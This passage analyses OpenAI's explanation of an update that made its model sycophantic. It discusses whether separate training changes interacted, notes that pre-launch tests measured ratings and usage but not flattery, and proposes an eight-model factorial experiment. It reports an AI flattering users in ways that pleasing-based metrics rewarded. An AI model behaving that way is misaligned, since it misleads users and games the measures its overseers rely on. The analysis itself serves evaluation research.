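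OpenAI's account is more useful for forming hypotheses than for choosing between them. OpenAI writes that the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused sycophancy in combination, which would be an interaction. But it also says its tests before the launch did not track sycophancy. Each change could have made the model more sycophantic by itself while looking beneficial on the other measures, in which case no interaction would be needed to explain the sycophancy.

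OpenAI had run a randomized comparison before the launch, giving a small share of users the new model. That design can establish the effect of the whole update well, but only on the outcomes the company measures. Those included ratings and usage, and the users seemed to like the new model. If people enjoy flattery, it could improve these numbers, even though it was the problem the test needed to detect.

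OpenAI could have settled much of this with models it may already have had, since it says it often tests adjustments separately before combining them. A full test of the three named changes needs eight models, one for each on/off combination, all trained from the same checkpoint. OpenAI would score each model for sycophancy under both system prompts, with several training runs per combination if the effects were small. Comparing the eight models would show whether the feedback reward was enough by itself to cause the flattery, and comparing the two prompts would show how much of it an instruction could hide.
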